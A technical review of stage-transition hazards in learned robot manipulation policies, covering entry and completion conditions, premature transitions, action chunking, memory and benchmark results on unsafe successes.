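# Stage-transition hazards in robot tasks: how a policy enters an unsafe stage, and how to detect and prevent it

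## What a stage is and when a change of stage is dangerous

A stage-transition hazard is a danger that arises when a robot starts the next step of a task before its surroundings are ready for it. This can happen even when the robot performs each step well. For example, the arm may reach into a cupboard while the door is still swinging, or the gripper may open while the object is still in mid-air. The subject belongs to robotic manipulation, the part of robotics concerned with grasping, carrying and placing things.

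Engineers traditionally built such robots from separate programs for perception, planning and control, and the code usually had a place between steps where someone could add a test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how single neural networks that do all three jobs are becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots. Such a network has no obvious place for a test between "open the door" and "reach in".

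### Policies, rollouts and action chunks

A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to its next movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy whose inputs are camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions. A visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy.

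Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training then adjusts the network so as to maximise the sum, over all time steps *t*, of

log π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁ … *o*ₜ, *l*),

where *a*ₜ is the movement the person made, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ are the observations up to that moment and *l* is the instruction. Nothing in this sum refers to a door being open or a jar having something under it. If the demonstrators always opened the door before reaching in, the policy will tend to do the same, but it reproduces a regularity in the data and tests no condition.

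Many policies also output movements in batches, a practice that *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) popularised in robot imitation learning. Every *k* steps, their policy receives one observation and outputs the next *k* movements, called an action chunk, which the robot performs in order. Small errors in imitation compound from one decision to the next, and chunking cuts the number of decisions by a factor of *k*. But new information arrives abruptly, once per chunk, which can make the motion jerky. To reduce this, they computed a new chunk at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions.

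How many movements a policy predicts and how many the robot carries out before the next prediction are separate choices. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, varied both for π0.5, a widely used VLA, on tasks with moving objects. Predicting about one second ahead worked best. The best number of movements to execute depended on how far training had gone: five for an early version of the policy, fifteen for a later one. At the 20 movements per second of their conveyor-belt task, fifteen last three quarters of a second, in which the faster belt travels almost four centimetres. Nor was a shorter chunk a dependable cure. The later version hardly moved in the first steps of each chunk, so asking it for a new one sooner produced the same slow start again. (Their real-robot comparisons rest on 15 to 20 trials per setting, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

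A stage can end in the middle of an action chunk. The policy has then already chosen the first movements of the next stage, using an image taken too early to show whether the current stage ended well.

### Three sets of states

Take a robot that has to put a glass jar into a cabinet. It opens the door, reaches in with the jar, releases it, withdraws the arm and closes the door. (Picking the jar up would be a stage of its own; leave it aside.) A stage is a part of a procedure with its own conditions for beginning, its own safety limits and its own test of being finished. Write *x* for the physical state of the robot and its surroundings: positions, speeds, contacts, forces. Stage *i* is then three sets of such states:

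- *E*ᵢ, the entry condition: the states from which the stage may safely begin.
- *L*ᵢ, the safety limits: the states in which everything must remain while the stage runs.
- *C*ᵢ, the completion condition: the states in which the stage counts as finished.

For the jar, a first attempt at filling them in might look like this.

| Stage | May begin when | Must hold throughout | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
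| Open the door | the hand has the handle and nobody stands in the door's path | the pull stays below what the hinge can bear | the door rests at its stop and the hand has let go |
| Reach in | the door rests at its stop and the shelf has a free place | the grip stays firm; jar and arm keep clear of frame and contents | the whole jar is inside, with its base on the shelf |
| Release the jar | the shelf carries the jar's weight, away from the edge | the hand keeps still while the fingers open | the fingers are clear and the jar stands still |
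| Withdraw the arm | no finger touches the jar | the arm keeps clear of the jar; the door stays open | the arm is outside the door's path |
| Close the door | the doorway is empty and the jar stands wholly inside | the push stays gentle | the door is shut and the jar still stands |

Robot programming has long used this three-part form. *SkiROS2* (Mayr, Rovida and Krueger, 2023) presents a control platform in which every skill can have pre-conditions, hold-conditions and post-conditions. The software checks pre-conditions before the skill starts, hold-conditions at every cycle while it runs, and post-conditions at the end. If the post-conditions do not hold, the skill counts as failed even if it completed all its movements. *PDDL2.1* (2011) describes a language for stating planning problems in which an action with a duration can likewise have conditions for its start, its end and the time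 between.

SkiROS2, however, checks its conditions against a stored model of the world, with entries such as "the arm has a gripper", whereas the sets above contain actual states of the world. A robot can only estimate those states, and if its estimate is wrong, a check can pass while the jar hangs over the edge.

### When a transition is safe

Suppose the robot goes from stage *i* to stage *i*+1 at time *t*. The transition is safe if

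*x*ₜ ∈ *C*ᵢ ∩ *E*ᵢ₊₁, and *x*ᵤ ∈ *L*ᵢ₊₁ from *u* = *t* until stage *i*+1 ends.

A change of stage is safe when the old stage is complete, the state of the world is suitable for the new stage, and the new stage's limits are met from the first instant.

Checking only the next stage's entry condition can be unsafe, because people write such conditions with the next step in mind, and a later stage may depend on what an earlier one left behind. For example, a door that is open wide enough but not yet at its stop lets the arm in, but can swing back onto it during the withdrawal. A perfectly written entry condition would probably be enough, at least for safety. Starting the next stage before the current one is complete is a premature transition, even if nothing goes wrong immediately.

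Finishing one stage does not guarantee that the next can start from the resulting state. For example, a door-opening stage may count as finished at 60 degrees, while an arm carrying a wide jar through the door in the next stage needs 80. A robot that stops at 70 degrees has finished the first stage but has not opened the door wide enough for the next. This passing of a physical state from one skill to the next is called the handover.

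The clause about limits covers a hazard that conditions on position tend to miss. An arm may cross the room quickly and safely, then reach the right place at the open cabinet while still moving at crossing speed. If the speed limit inside the cabinet is lower, the robot breaks it as soon as the new stage begins, because the arm cannot slow down instantly.

Planning software uses a stronger condition. According to *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019), the planner searches for sequences in which the postconditions of each skill satisfy the preconditions of the next, that is, *C*ᵢ ⊆ *E*ᵢ₊₁. If they do, the designer knows before the robot moves that the next stage can start from any state in which the previous one finishes properly. Otherwise, a person or a program has to check the state the robot actually reached. The review also describes robots that learn to judge such conditions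 with a probabilistic classifier, which outputs a probability rather than a yes or no.

Rules for parts of the jar example already exist. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines safety rules for simulated household tasks. For example, a robot may reach into a fixture only when the fixture is fully open, let go of an object only once the object is fully inside, and start a skill only when the local preconditions for safety hold.

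### The same movement can be required or harmful

A robot putting a jar in a cabinet has to open its gripper once the jar is resting on the shelf, but the same motor command breaks the jar if the arm is still above a tiled floor.

Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare list four types of unsafe command, and the gripper's command to open can be unsafe in all four ways. The command may never come, so that the withdrawing arm drags the jar off the shelf. It may come over the floor, where opening is unsafe. It may come too early, when the jar is only halfway across the sill. Or the gripper may stop opening too soon and leave a finger hooked under the rim. A map of places where the gripper must stay shut would show only the case over the floor.

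Hazards in aviation also depend on the stage. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, lists dangerous conditions for an aircraft on the ground. They include braking too little on landing and braking after V1, the speed beyond which the crew must continue a takeoff.

Whether contact is dangerous also depends on the stage. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tests for robot policies, treats contact between the gripper and the object it has to move as necessary, and contact between that object and a fragile neighbour as a possible violation. A plain count of collisions would not distinguish between the two. A program that monitors for danger therefore has to be given the robot's current stage or infer it.

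### Failure, hazard and harm

This report distinguishes between task failure, harm and hazard, which everyday speech runs together. Task failure means that the robot did not reach the goal. Harm is the damage, which safety engineers call a loss or an accident. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury or damage to property. He defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment.

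A hazard therefore does not always lead to harm. The handbook gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from people. The handbook also restricts the term to states that the designers never want to occur. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, a jar held firmly above the floor is not a hazard, because the robot has to carry it somewhere. A jar slipping from the robot's grip is a hazard, and so is a jar that leans against the inside of a closed cabinet door and will fall on whoever opens it.

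A robot that stops in front of the cabinet and holds the jar until time runs out has failed without endangering anything. If it instead leaves the jar leaning in the cabinet and shuts the door, it has created a hazard, but a test that checks only the goal records a success. Luo and colleagues call this *unsafe success*. In their leading example, a robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. The bottle falls as the policy moves the can, but the can reaches the plate, so a conventional checker marks the rollout as successful. A safe robot would reach the same end state after moving the bottle first.

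*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) formalizes this idea with two sets of rollouts: those that succeed and those that stay safe throughout. The aim is a high probability that a rollout belongs to both sets. A rollout that succeeds but does not stay safe throughout is an unsafe success. An ordinary success rate counts both safe and unsafe successes, so it can rise while the rate of safe success stays the same.

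An unsafe success is a rollout that reaches the goal but breaks a safety requirement on the way or leaves a hazard behind. Some violations cannot be seen in the final state. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) includes a successful rollout in which the contact force exceeded its limit and returned below it within a single control step. In another, the robot displaced a bystander object, which stayed displaced until the end. Other violations appear only after the goal is reached, such as when a badly placed object rolls away, so Luo and colleagues keep their simulation running for another five seconds. The number of unsafe successes a test finds therefore depends partly on how long monitoring continues.

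### The commitment point

Starting a stage too early rarely causes damage immediately, and the robot often still has time to stop before any harm can occur.

To score the coffee can task and similar ones, Luo and colleagues identify the first point at which moving the target could break the safety relation, here the can's support of the bottle. Depending on the task, this may be when the can lifts off the table or when it has shifted by a set distance. Approaching or grasping the can does not count, unless the grasp already upsets the bottle. A violation occurs if the policy reaches this point before it has dealt with the bottle.

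In any stage, the commitment point is the first moment when continuing can cause the harm that the unmet entry condition is meant to prevent. If the cabinet door is only half open, moving the arm towards it is a premature transition, but the first few centimetres are harmless. The arm reaches the commitment point when the jar is so close to the door's edge that continuing could make them collide.

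Action chunks reduce that margin. A chunk of fifteen movements lasts three quarters of a second, during which a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 15 centimetres. If the door is closer than 15 centimetres, a check that runs only between chunks can come too late. Stopping is also not always safe past the point of no return. An aircraft that has passed V1, for example, may not have enough runway left to stop. Similarly, freezing a gripper with its fingers half open may be worse than closing it again.

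### Two meanings of "stage"

The word "stage" has two meanings in the literature. Huang and colleagues use it for successive parts of an execution, as in the table above. Luo and colleagues use it for the period before, during or after the whole manipulation, and they assign each test to the earliest period in which the robot should have changed its behaviour for safety. Under their scheme, a bottle standing on the jar's lid is an initial hazard, a glass knocked over on the way in is an execution hazard, and a jar left on the shelf's edge is a final-state hazard, however many steps the procedure has. From here on, "stage" alone means a step of the procedure.

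### Procedural safety and grades of evidence

The broader name for the subject is procedural safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature up to April 2026, defines it as maintaining task order, preconditions, constraints and recoverable states across a rollout. The survey lists it alongside physical safety (harm to people, robot or objects), operational safety (avoiding states in which the robot should no longer continue on its own) and semantic safety (hazardous or misunderstood instructions). The three sets cover preconditions and constraints, and the transition condition covers order. Recoverability further requires the robot to stay in states from which it can still correct a mistake. For example, it can recover from putting a jar on the wrong shelf but not from breaking it.

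The survey also sorts the evidence behind safety claims into three grades. A *formal guarantee* is a proof within an explicit model, such as a proof that a controller never opens the gripper unless the variable "jar on shelf" is true. That proof doesn't show that the variable matches what is actually on the shelf. *Statistical support* is a bound on the probability of failure or a calibrated estimate of risk, such as that a monitor misses at most one early release in twenty. It no longer applies when conditions differ from those used to produce it, for example when the robot handles a transparent jar after calibration on tins. An *empirical result* is what happened in particular tests, and it doesn't guarantee the same outcome with other cabinets or in rare events.

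Kim and colleagues also ask what the evidence is about, since a proof about a plan is different evidence from a measurement of contact forces. A robot can follow a formally verified plan, with every stage in the right order, and still hit the door frame with the jar. Similarly, they count a policy's ability to handle noise or unfamiliar scenes as evidence about safety only if the tests tie the disturbance to a hazard, such as a collision or too much force.

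## How a policy passes from a safe stage into an unsafe one

A robot can enter an unsafe stage because it moves on at the wrong moment, carries a bad state into the new stage, can't tell two stages apart from its camera images, or follows an outdated plan. These causes produce different signs, and some leave far less time to respond than others. The differences matter to anyone building a runtime monitor, a program that watches a rollout and reports when a condition breaks or failure looks likely.

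### Moving on at the wrong moment

A transition is premature if, for example, the arm sets off with the jar while the cabinet door is still swinging towards its stop. The arm passes the commitment point near the door's edge, and the door bounces off its stop and hits the glass jar. A monitor can detect the fault from the door's angle and speed as soon as the arm turns towards the cabinet. If the arm has 30 centimetres to go at 20 centimetres per second, it has 1.5 seconds to stop.

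A premature release leaves almost no time to react. A jar dropped from ten centimetres lands after about a seventh of a second, and a robot making 20 movements per second completes fewer than three in that time. A monitor that waits for the jar to fall will act too late, so it has to intercept the command to open the gripper. It should check the load on the wrist first, because if the arm still carries the jar's full weight, the shelf carries none of it.

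The opposite error is staying in a stage too long. For example, a policy opening a cabinet door may keep pulling after the door reaches its stop, until the hinge breaks or the cabinet tips forward. The force on the handle rises while the door's angle stays the same, and a monitor can detect this within a few sensor readings, usually before anything breaks.

Sometimes the policy never leaves a stage. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) reports that a real two-armed robot running π0.5 could stay stuck after a failed grasp until time ran out. This is a task failure but probably not a hazard. A timer is enough to detect it if the designer knows how long the stage normally takes.

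A policy can also skip a prerequisite. Suppose a cup stands where the jar should go. The demonstrators always moved the cup first, but the policy reaches straight in and pushes it off the shelf. This resembles a premature transition, but waiting would not help, because the cup will not move by itself. A monitor that can only delay the next stage is therefore not enough, and something has to send the robot back to the missing step. Here the cup is visible before the arm crosses the sill. Other prerequisites, such as switching off the shelf's heating, leave no visible trace, so a monitor needs a record of which steps took place.

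In Xu and colleagues' results, a policy sometimes moved on to a later step without completing an earlier one. In a simulated household, the robot had to go to a radio, pick it up, press its button and put it on the table. π0.5 picked the radio up in 10% of runs and put it down in 10%, but never pressed the button. In the run they show in detail, the policy predicted placing the radio as the next subtask after the pickup. A version with a written memory of completed steps did better (30% picked up, 10% pressed, 20% put down). Both versions put the radio down more often than they pressed its button, so some runs must have continued without a successful press. In some of these runs, the robot may have tried to press the button and failed, which would mean it moved on too early but did not skip the step. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the gap between the two versions is weak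 evidence that the memory helps.

### Bringing a bad state along

A policy may change stage at the right moment and still pass on a state that causes trouble. Suppose the robot has grasped the jar near the rim, so that it hangs at a slant. The grip is firm and the jar travels well, so by the grasping stage's own completion condition all is in order. On the shelf only one edge of the base touches down, and when the fingers open the jar rocks and rolls. The slant was visible from the moment of the grasp, several seconds before any harm. A monitor can use it only if its rules include what the release needs, because neither grasping nor carrying forbids a slant. (Designers can also shape the end of one skill to suit the next, which is a different job from detecting the mismatch.)

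The result of a finished stage can also be undone later. Suppose a robot opens a door to its stop, lets go, and reaches inside. The transition is safe at that moment, but the door hangs slightly crooked, so it drifts back and hits the arm. This violates a constraint of the later stages, that the door stays open. The wrist camera now points at the shelf and can't see the door, so a monitor needs a view of it from somewhere else. The monitor also has to keep checking that the door is open after the opening stage has ended. Once the door starts to swing, there is perhaps a second or two to react before it hits the arm. The hold-conditions in SkiROS2 can do this check if someone has listed "door open" among them and a sensor keeps that entry up to date.

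Small errors are harder to catch. Kim and colleagues describe errors that stay dormant until a later contact, so a robot looks competent at each step while the risk builds. For example, a robot might have to stand a jar eight centimetres wide with its front flush with the shelf's edge, which puts the jar's centre four centimetres behind the edge. The grasp is off by 1.5 centimetres, the jar slips by 1 centimetre on the way, the arm stops 1 centimetre short, and the opening fingers drag the jar forward by another centimetre. If each stage tolerates two centimetres of error, every stage passes. But the errors add up to 4.5 centimetres, so the jar's centre is beyond the edge and it falls.

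A monitor that compares each stage only with its own tolerance would raise no alarm, because it doesn't measure the error accumulated across stages. The last chance to measure that error is just before the release. A monitor that checked the distance from the jar to the edge at that point would detect that only half a centimetre of margin was left, and could keep the gripper closed.

### Scenes that look alike

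When the cabinet door is half open and the robot's hand is empty, the jar may still be on a counter outside the camera's view, or it may already be on the shelf behind the door. The policy should pull the door open in the first case and push it shut in the second. If it pulls in the second case, it may then reach in again and knock over the jar it has just put there.

*KEMO* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term stage ambiguity for cases where similar observations belong to different task states and require different actions. More training on the same images does not remove the ambiguity, because imitation training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrators' mix of actions. If two stages look the same, and demonstrators pulled in a share *p* of those moments and pushed in the rest, the best-fitting policy without memory pulls with probability *p* in either stage. It is then wrong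 with probability 1 − *p* when it should pull and *p* when it should push. At *p* = 0.5, it is wrong half the time. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) defines a task's memory length as the shortest history the task requires, and once this exceeds the history the policy receives, only memory can resolve the ambiguity.

A monitor that receives the same single image has the same limitation. It needs a log with entries such as "jar released" so that it can raise an alarm when the door-opening stage begins a second time, several seconds before the arm reaches the shelf.

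*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest experiment on this cause. It adds various kinds of memory to the same VLA, π0.5, and tests it on 16 simulated tabletop tasks in which identical images can require different actions. Without memory, π0.5 succeeded in 17.9% of attempts. With the best kind, which feeds the policy visual features from images spread evenly over the run so far, it succeeded in 44.5%. In a task where the robot has to swing a cube back and forth a set number of times, success rose from 36% to 92%. On four real-robot tasks, the same memory raised the number of successes from 4 to 25 out of 40.

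In another test, the simulator gave the policy the correct next step and the object's position in the image, and success rose to 84.1%. With the correct step but no position, the policy succeeded only 49.6% of the time, often failing because it wasn't told which object the step referred to. In one task, the robot has to press a button exactly when a moving cube reaches its target. Success there was only 49.7% even with both step and position, so giving a policy the right next stage doesn't ensure that it begins that stage at the right moment.

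These tasks are a deliberately hard selection. Dai and colleagues note that policies without memory already do well on most older benchmarks, so the gap gives little idea of how often scenes look alike in an ordinary kitchen. (People scored 90.5%, but they only had to choose the next step from a list while a planner carried it out perfectly.)

What the memory contains seems to matter a great deal. Zeng, Ye and colleagues had a real two-armed robot cover three blocks from left to right and then uncover them from right to left, so that several views recur. Their results over 12 trials per method were:

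| Policy | Full successes | Average steps completed in order, of six |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 0 | 1.3 |
| With the most recent images | 1 | 0.7 |
| With images from moments when the scene changed | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus extra training weight near those moments | 9 | 5.25 |

A difference of three successes to none in 12 trials could be due to chance. The large improvement is in the last row, where both memory and training differ from plain π0.5, so it can't be attributed to memory alone. In a sandwich-making task, π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 12 trials without memory, perhaps because the growing stack shows how far the robot has got.

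Recent images did little for the block-covering robot, but they helped another policy, apparently because it needed them to choose its next movement within a subtask. That policy, from *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), receives one subtask at a time while a separate evaluator tracks progress. Removing recent images from the policy alone cut the average success length from 7.35 steps to 3.76, even though the evaluator kept its history. *MEM* (2026) similarly separates long-term memory of which parts of a recipe are done from short-term memory of an object that the arm now hides. A robot putting a jar away needs both a lasting record that the jar went in and the last second of video, which shows whether the jar's base touched the shelf before the hand blocked the view.

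In the same system, most of the shortfall on one picking-up task remained even when the subtask changed with perfect timing, using the simulator's true state instead of a learned estimate. The policy still often failed to make the grasp within its allowed number of movements.

### Chunks that run past the boundary

Suppose the policy receives an image of the door at 80 degrees and outputs a chunk of fifteen movements, five to finish the pull and ten to start reaching in. At the third movement, the hand slips off the handle and the door stops short. The robot still carries out the other twelve, moving the jar toward a doorway that the door partly blocks.

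This cause is easier to monitor in one respect, because the plan exists before the robot carries it out. A program can search the chunk for the point where the gripper command changes or the motion slows, and require a new image there. Arms tend to slow down around contacts, grasps and releases, and policies that learned from demonstrations reproduce the slowing in their predictions. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly runs each chunk up to the first marked dip in predicted speed, then discards the rest and gets a new chunk from the policy.

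Nie and colleagues compared stopping at the dips with executing a fixed number of movements per image, using the same trained π0.5 policies on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The success rate was 48.8% with 5 movements per image, 57.8% with 25, and 53.4% with the whole chunk of 50. Stopping at the dips gave 64.2%. On real robots, it raised success from 50.7% with whole chunks to 70.4%. The study did not count unsafe crossings, so a safety benefit is plausible but untested.

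Disagreement between consecutive chunks is a second clue. Where two chunks overlap, both predict movements for the same moments, and *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) treats an unusually large disagreement between these predictions as a sign that something relevant to the task has happened. It uses this sign to decide which images to store. A monitor could use the same signal near a transition, but only after the second chunk has been predicted. If the robot runs each chunk to its end, there is no overlap to compare.

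The conveyor-belt tests suggested that shortening the chunk does not reliably help, and results from other experiments are mixed. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success was 75.9% when the policy received an image after every movement, 71.0% when it received one every 25 movements, and 53.9% when it received one every 50. But *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different policy on part of LIBERO, with success rising from 16.0% at 2 movements per image to 40.0% at 15. Very long chunks seem to lower success in most tests. *When to Switch* (2026) found that success declined at the longest settings and attributed this to drift, which grows the longer a robot moves without a new image.

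*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that could reconcile most of this. People who demonstrate a task remember what they have just done, while most policies receive only the latest image or two. A long action chunk substitutes for memory because the robot finishes what it started without having to work out again where it is in the task.

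To test this, they trained the same kind of policy on demonstrations from two kinds of expert, one that chose its movements from the current state alone and one that also used the past. Policies trained on the first expert generally succeeded most often when they took a new image after every movement, while those trained on the second did better when they made more movements between images. When policies were given a long enough history, the benefit of making more movements between images disappeared, and the most reactive policies did best.

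A rival explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues also took measures against such errors on a furniture-assembly task, but these changed the result much less than changing the expert did. They acknowledge that in an earlier experiment, long execution still helped with an expert that used no history. They guess that this happened because the training set was small or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. The memory explanation currently looks better, based on four simulated and two real tasks.

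If this explanation is right, chunk length and look-alike scenes are linked problems. Shorter chunks let a policy cross fewer stage boundaries without a new image, but a policy without memory then has to infer its stage from a single image more often, and it may get it wrong whenever scenes look alike. In one of Nie and colleagues' bottle-handling tasks, success was 0.3% at 5 movements per image and 79.3% at 25, so shortening the chunks to 5 for safety would have left a robot that almost never finished the task. They did not test whether memory was the reason.

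### The same causes as unsafe control actions

These causes can be checked against an independent list, the four types of unsafe command from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) already applied to the gripper. The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". The two types that concern timing are commands given "too early, too late, or in the wrong order" and continuous commands that last too long or stop too soon.

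Timing faults and duration faults are easy to confuse. An aircraft's automatic brakes have a timing fault if they come on too late after touchdown, and a duration fault if they come on promptly but release before the aircraft has slowed down. If "start braking" and "stop braking" are separate commands, neither has a duration, and the second fault becomes a stop command given too early, which is a timing fault. In robots, pulling a door is a continuous command, while opening a gripper is often a single switch.

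| Cause | Unsafe command in the jar example | Form in STPA | Possible reason, in STPA's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature transition | Reach in while the door swings | Too early | The control algorithm contains no test of the door |
| Late transition | Keep pulling at the stop | Applied too long | The controller ignores feedback about force |
| Skipped prerequisite | Reach in before moving the cup | Wrong order | The algorithm lacks the step |
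| Unusable handover | Release a slanted jar | Hazardous to give | Feedback about the slant has no effect on the decision |
| Finished stage undone | Keep reaching in as the door drifts back | Applied too long | The algorithm assumes the door stayed open |
| Look-alike scenes | Reach in a second time | Hazardous to give | The necessary feedback, a record of the past, does not exist |
| Chunk past the boundary | Reach in after losing the handle | Too early | Feedback arrives too late |
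| Accumulated small errors | Release the jar over the edge | Hazardous to give | No sensor measures the total offset |

Some of these assignments are debatable. For example, reaching in a second time could equally count as a command in the wrong order. The handbook's separation of an unsafe command from its cause matters more. An analyst should first write "the arm reaches in while the door is moving", which describes what happens, and leave "because the policy misjudged the door" for a later step. A transition check based on the first wording stops the arm whatever the cause, while a check for one particular cause, such as a poor image, misses unsafe commands that have other causes.

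The handbook also claims that its four categories are provably complete, but this applies only to the forms an unsafe command can take. People still have to identify the contexts, and the analysis will miss a cup on the shelf if nobody thinks of it. The handbook also describes a flaw that fits learned policies well. A control algorithm may assume that its earlier commands worked, especially where no feedback would show otherwise. A robot that reaches in after losing its grip on the door handle is acting on that assumption.

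Deliberate tampering can produce the same errors. In their safety survey, Li and colleagues describe attackers who corrupt a policy's training data or alter the images, instructions or joint readings it receives in use. They warn that a single such disturbance can spread through a long sequence of actions. The robot may then start the wrong step, or start the right one too soon. A check against the actual state of the door or shelf can still catch the error if it doesn't rely on the same corrupted input.

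### How small error rates add up

STPA is a worst-case method and attaches no probabilities to its list. For a procedure with many stages, though, even rare errors matter. Suppose a policy makes a premature transition at 2% of boundaries (a round number, chosen for illustration), and that a procedure has ten boundaries. If the errors are independent, the share of runs with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 18.3%.

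Not all of these runs end in harm. If one in ten early starts gets past its commitment point, this happens at 0.2% of boundaries and in about 2% of runs with ten boundaries.

The 18.3% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. With the error rate fixed at 2% per boundary, the share of spoiled runs can range from 2%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, to 20%, if no run has more than one. So 18.3% is close to the worst case. Clustered errors spoil fewer runs overall but can make failures much more common in some places. If one kitchen in ten has a badly hung door, and the policy errs at 20% of boundaries there and never elsewhere, the average is still 2% per boundary. Only 8.9% of all runs go wrong, but 89% of the runs in that kitchen do.

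A different formula avoids the assumption. Let *q*ᵢ be the error rate at boundary *i* among runs that have had no error so far. The share of clean runs is then exactly

(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*₁₀),

whatever the dependence. The catch is that someone has to measure each *q*ᵢ in complete runs. Testing each stage from a tidy starting position gives different numbers, because a real run arrives at stage seven with whatever the first six have left behind.

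Published results on ordinary task failure suggest that the difference is large. *GaussVLA* (2026) reports results on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot receives up to five instructions in a row. With chunks of 20 movements, the policy completed the first instruction in 67.1% of runs. If each later instruction had the same chance of success, independent of the earlier ones, 13.6% of runs would complete all five, but only 6.3% did. Dividing each completion rate by the one before gives the success rate at each step among runs that got that far: 67%, 60%, 79%, 62% and 32%. The rise at the third instruction and the sharp drop at the fifth also appear with chunks of 10 and 50 movements, so the pattern is probably not noise. It could come from disorder that builds up in the scene or from harder instructions late in the sequence, but we can't tell which from the published table.

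Xu and colleagues' package-sorting test partly avoids the second possibility because the robot repeats the same job, placing four packages one after another with their barcodes facing up. π0.5 placed the first package in every run, the second in 25% of runs, and the third and fourth in none. The number of runs was probably small. Still, testing only the first placement would have given a success rate of 100%, and so a forecast of 100% for all four.

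## How often current robot policies finish a task unsafely

The package-sorting figures cover ordinary failures. Unsafe successes take more work to count because someone has to define in advance what is unsafe in each task, then check every rollout for it. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation. The share of successes they found unsafe ranges from about 15% to more than 70%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of tasks and rules.

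### Tasks with a planted hazard

For SafeStage, Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks with one hazard each. In 27 of them, the hazard exists before the robot moves, as with the bottle on the coffee can or a lemon in a bin the robot has to carry. In 40, it arises during the motion, for example because a stack of cans stands between an apple and its bin. In the other 30, the hazard is in the end result, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. Every task has at least one safe solution and a more direct unsafe one.

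The test for initial hazards compares the commitment point, *t*_commit, with *t*_resolve, the moment when the dependency becomes safe. In the coffee can task, *t*_resolve is when the bottle stands safely somewhere else. The rollout violates the rule if

*t*_commit < *t*_resolve.

If the robot never deals with the bottle, *t*_resolve never occurs, and any lift of the can is a violation, even if the bottle stays balanced. The test therefore counts hazards rather than breakages. A robot that never moves the can commits no violation.

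Luo and colleagues tested four policies on a simulated arm. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 output movements directly, while DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy also have components that model how the scene will change. None had been trained on these tasks. They ran 30 rollouts per task, for a total of 11,640 with each type of instruction. When the instruction named only the task, the policies reached the goal in 33.74% of rollouts and reached it safely in 9.84%, so 70.84% of the successes were unsafe.

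| Hazard | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes | Violations in all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the initial state | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 91.8% |
| During execution | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 67.9% |
| In the final state | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 52.1% |

Every policy had its highest violation rate on initial hazards, from 87.65% to 95.56%. In about 65% of all rollouts with an initial hazard, the robot disturbed the target too early and then never finished the task, so counting only unsafe successes would miss most of these violations.

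This is the skipped prerequisite described in the previous section. The instruction "Move the coffee can onto the plate" doesn't mention the bottle, and a policy that imitates demonstrations of moving cans will probably reach for the can first. But the results fit two explanations: the policy may not detect that the bottle depends on the can, or it may be unable to move the bottle first even when instructed to. Rollouts with the instruction to move only the bottle would help distinguish these explanations, but Luo and colleagues report none.

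### Naming the hazard in the instruction

The policy may act unsafely because the instruction doesn't mention the bottle, so Luo and colleagues tried two additions to the instruction. One was a general request to complete the task safely. The other described the exact hazard, in this case that the can supports the bottle and that the robot must not move the can until it has moved the bottle elsewhere.

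| Instruction | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.74% | 9.84% | 70.84% |
| With a general request for safety | 33.68% | 10.11% | 69.98% |
| With the exact hazard | 22.02% | 5.91% | 73.16% |

The general request made almost no difference, and the exact description lowered safe success, mostly because the robots finished fewer tasks overall. If the safe share of successes had stayed the same, the drop in completions would have lowered safe success from 9.84% to about 6.4%. The remaining fall of half a percentage point comes from a slightly lower safe share.

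Luo and colleagues did not test why the robots finished fewer tasks. The most likely explanation is that the training data contained few instructions of this kind. The longer version names a second object and contains a prohibition, which itself includes the words for moving the can. Mentioning a fragile object might even draw the arm towards it, which would fit the rise in violations during execution from 67.9% to 77.9%, but this is a guess. A control instruction with an equally long but harmless addition would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

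The description also did not change the order of actions. Violations of initial hazards went from 91.8% to 90.8%, even though the instruction now stated the missing step. Final-state violations fell from 52.1% to 45.7%, though this may be partly because fewer objects reached their destination.

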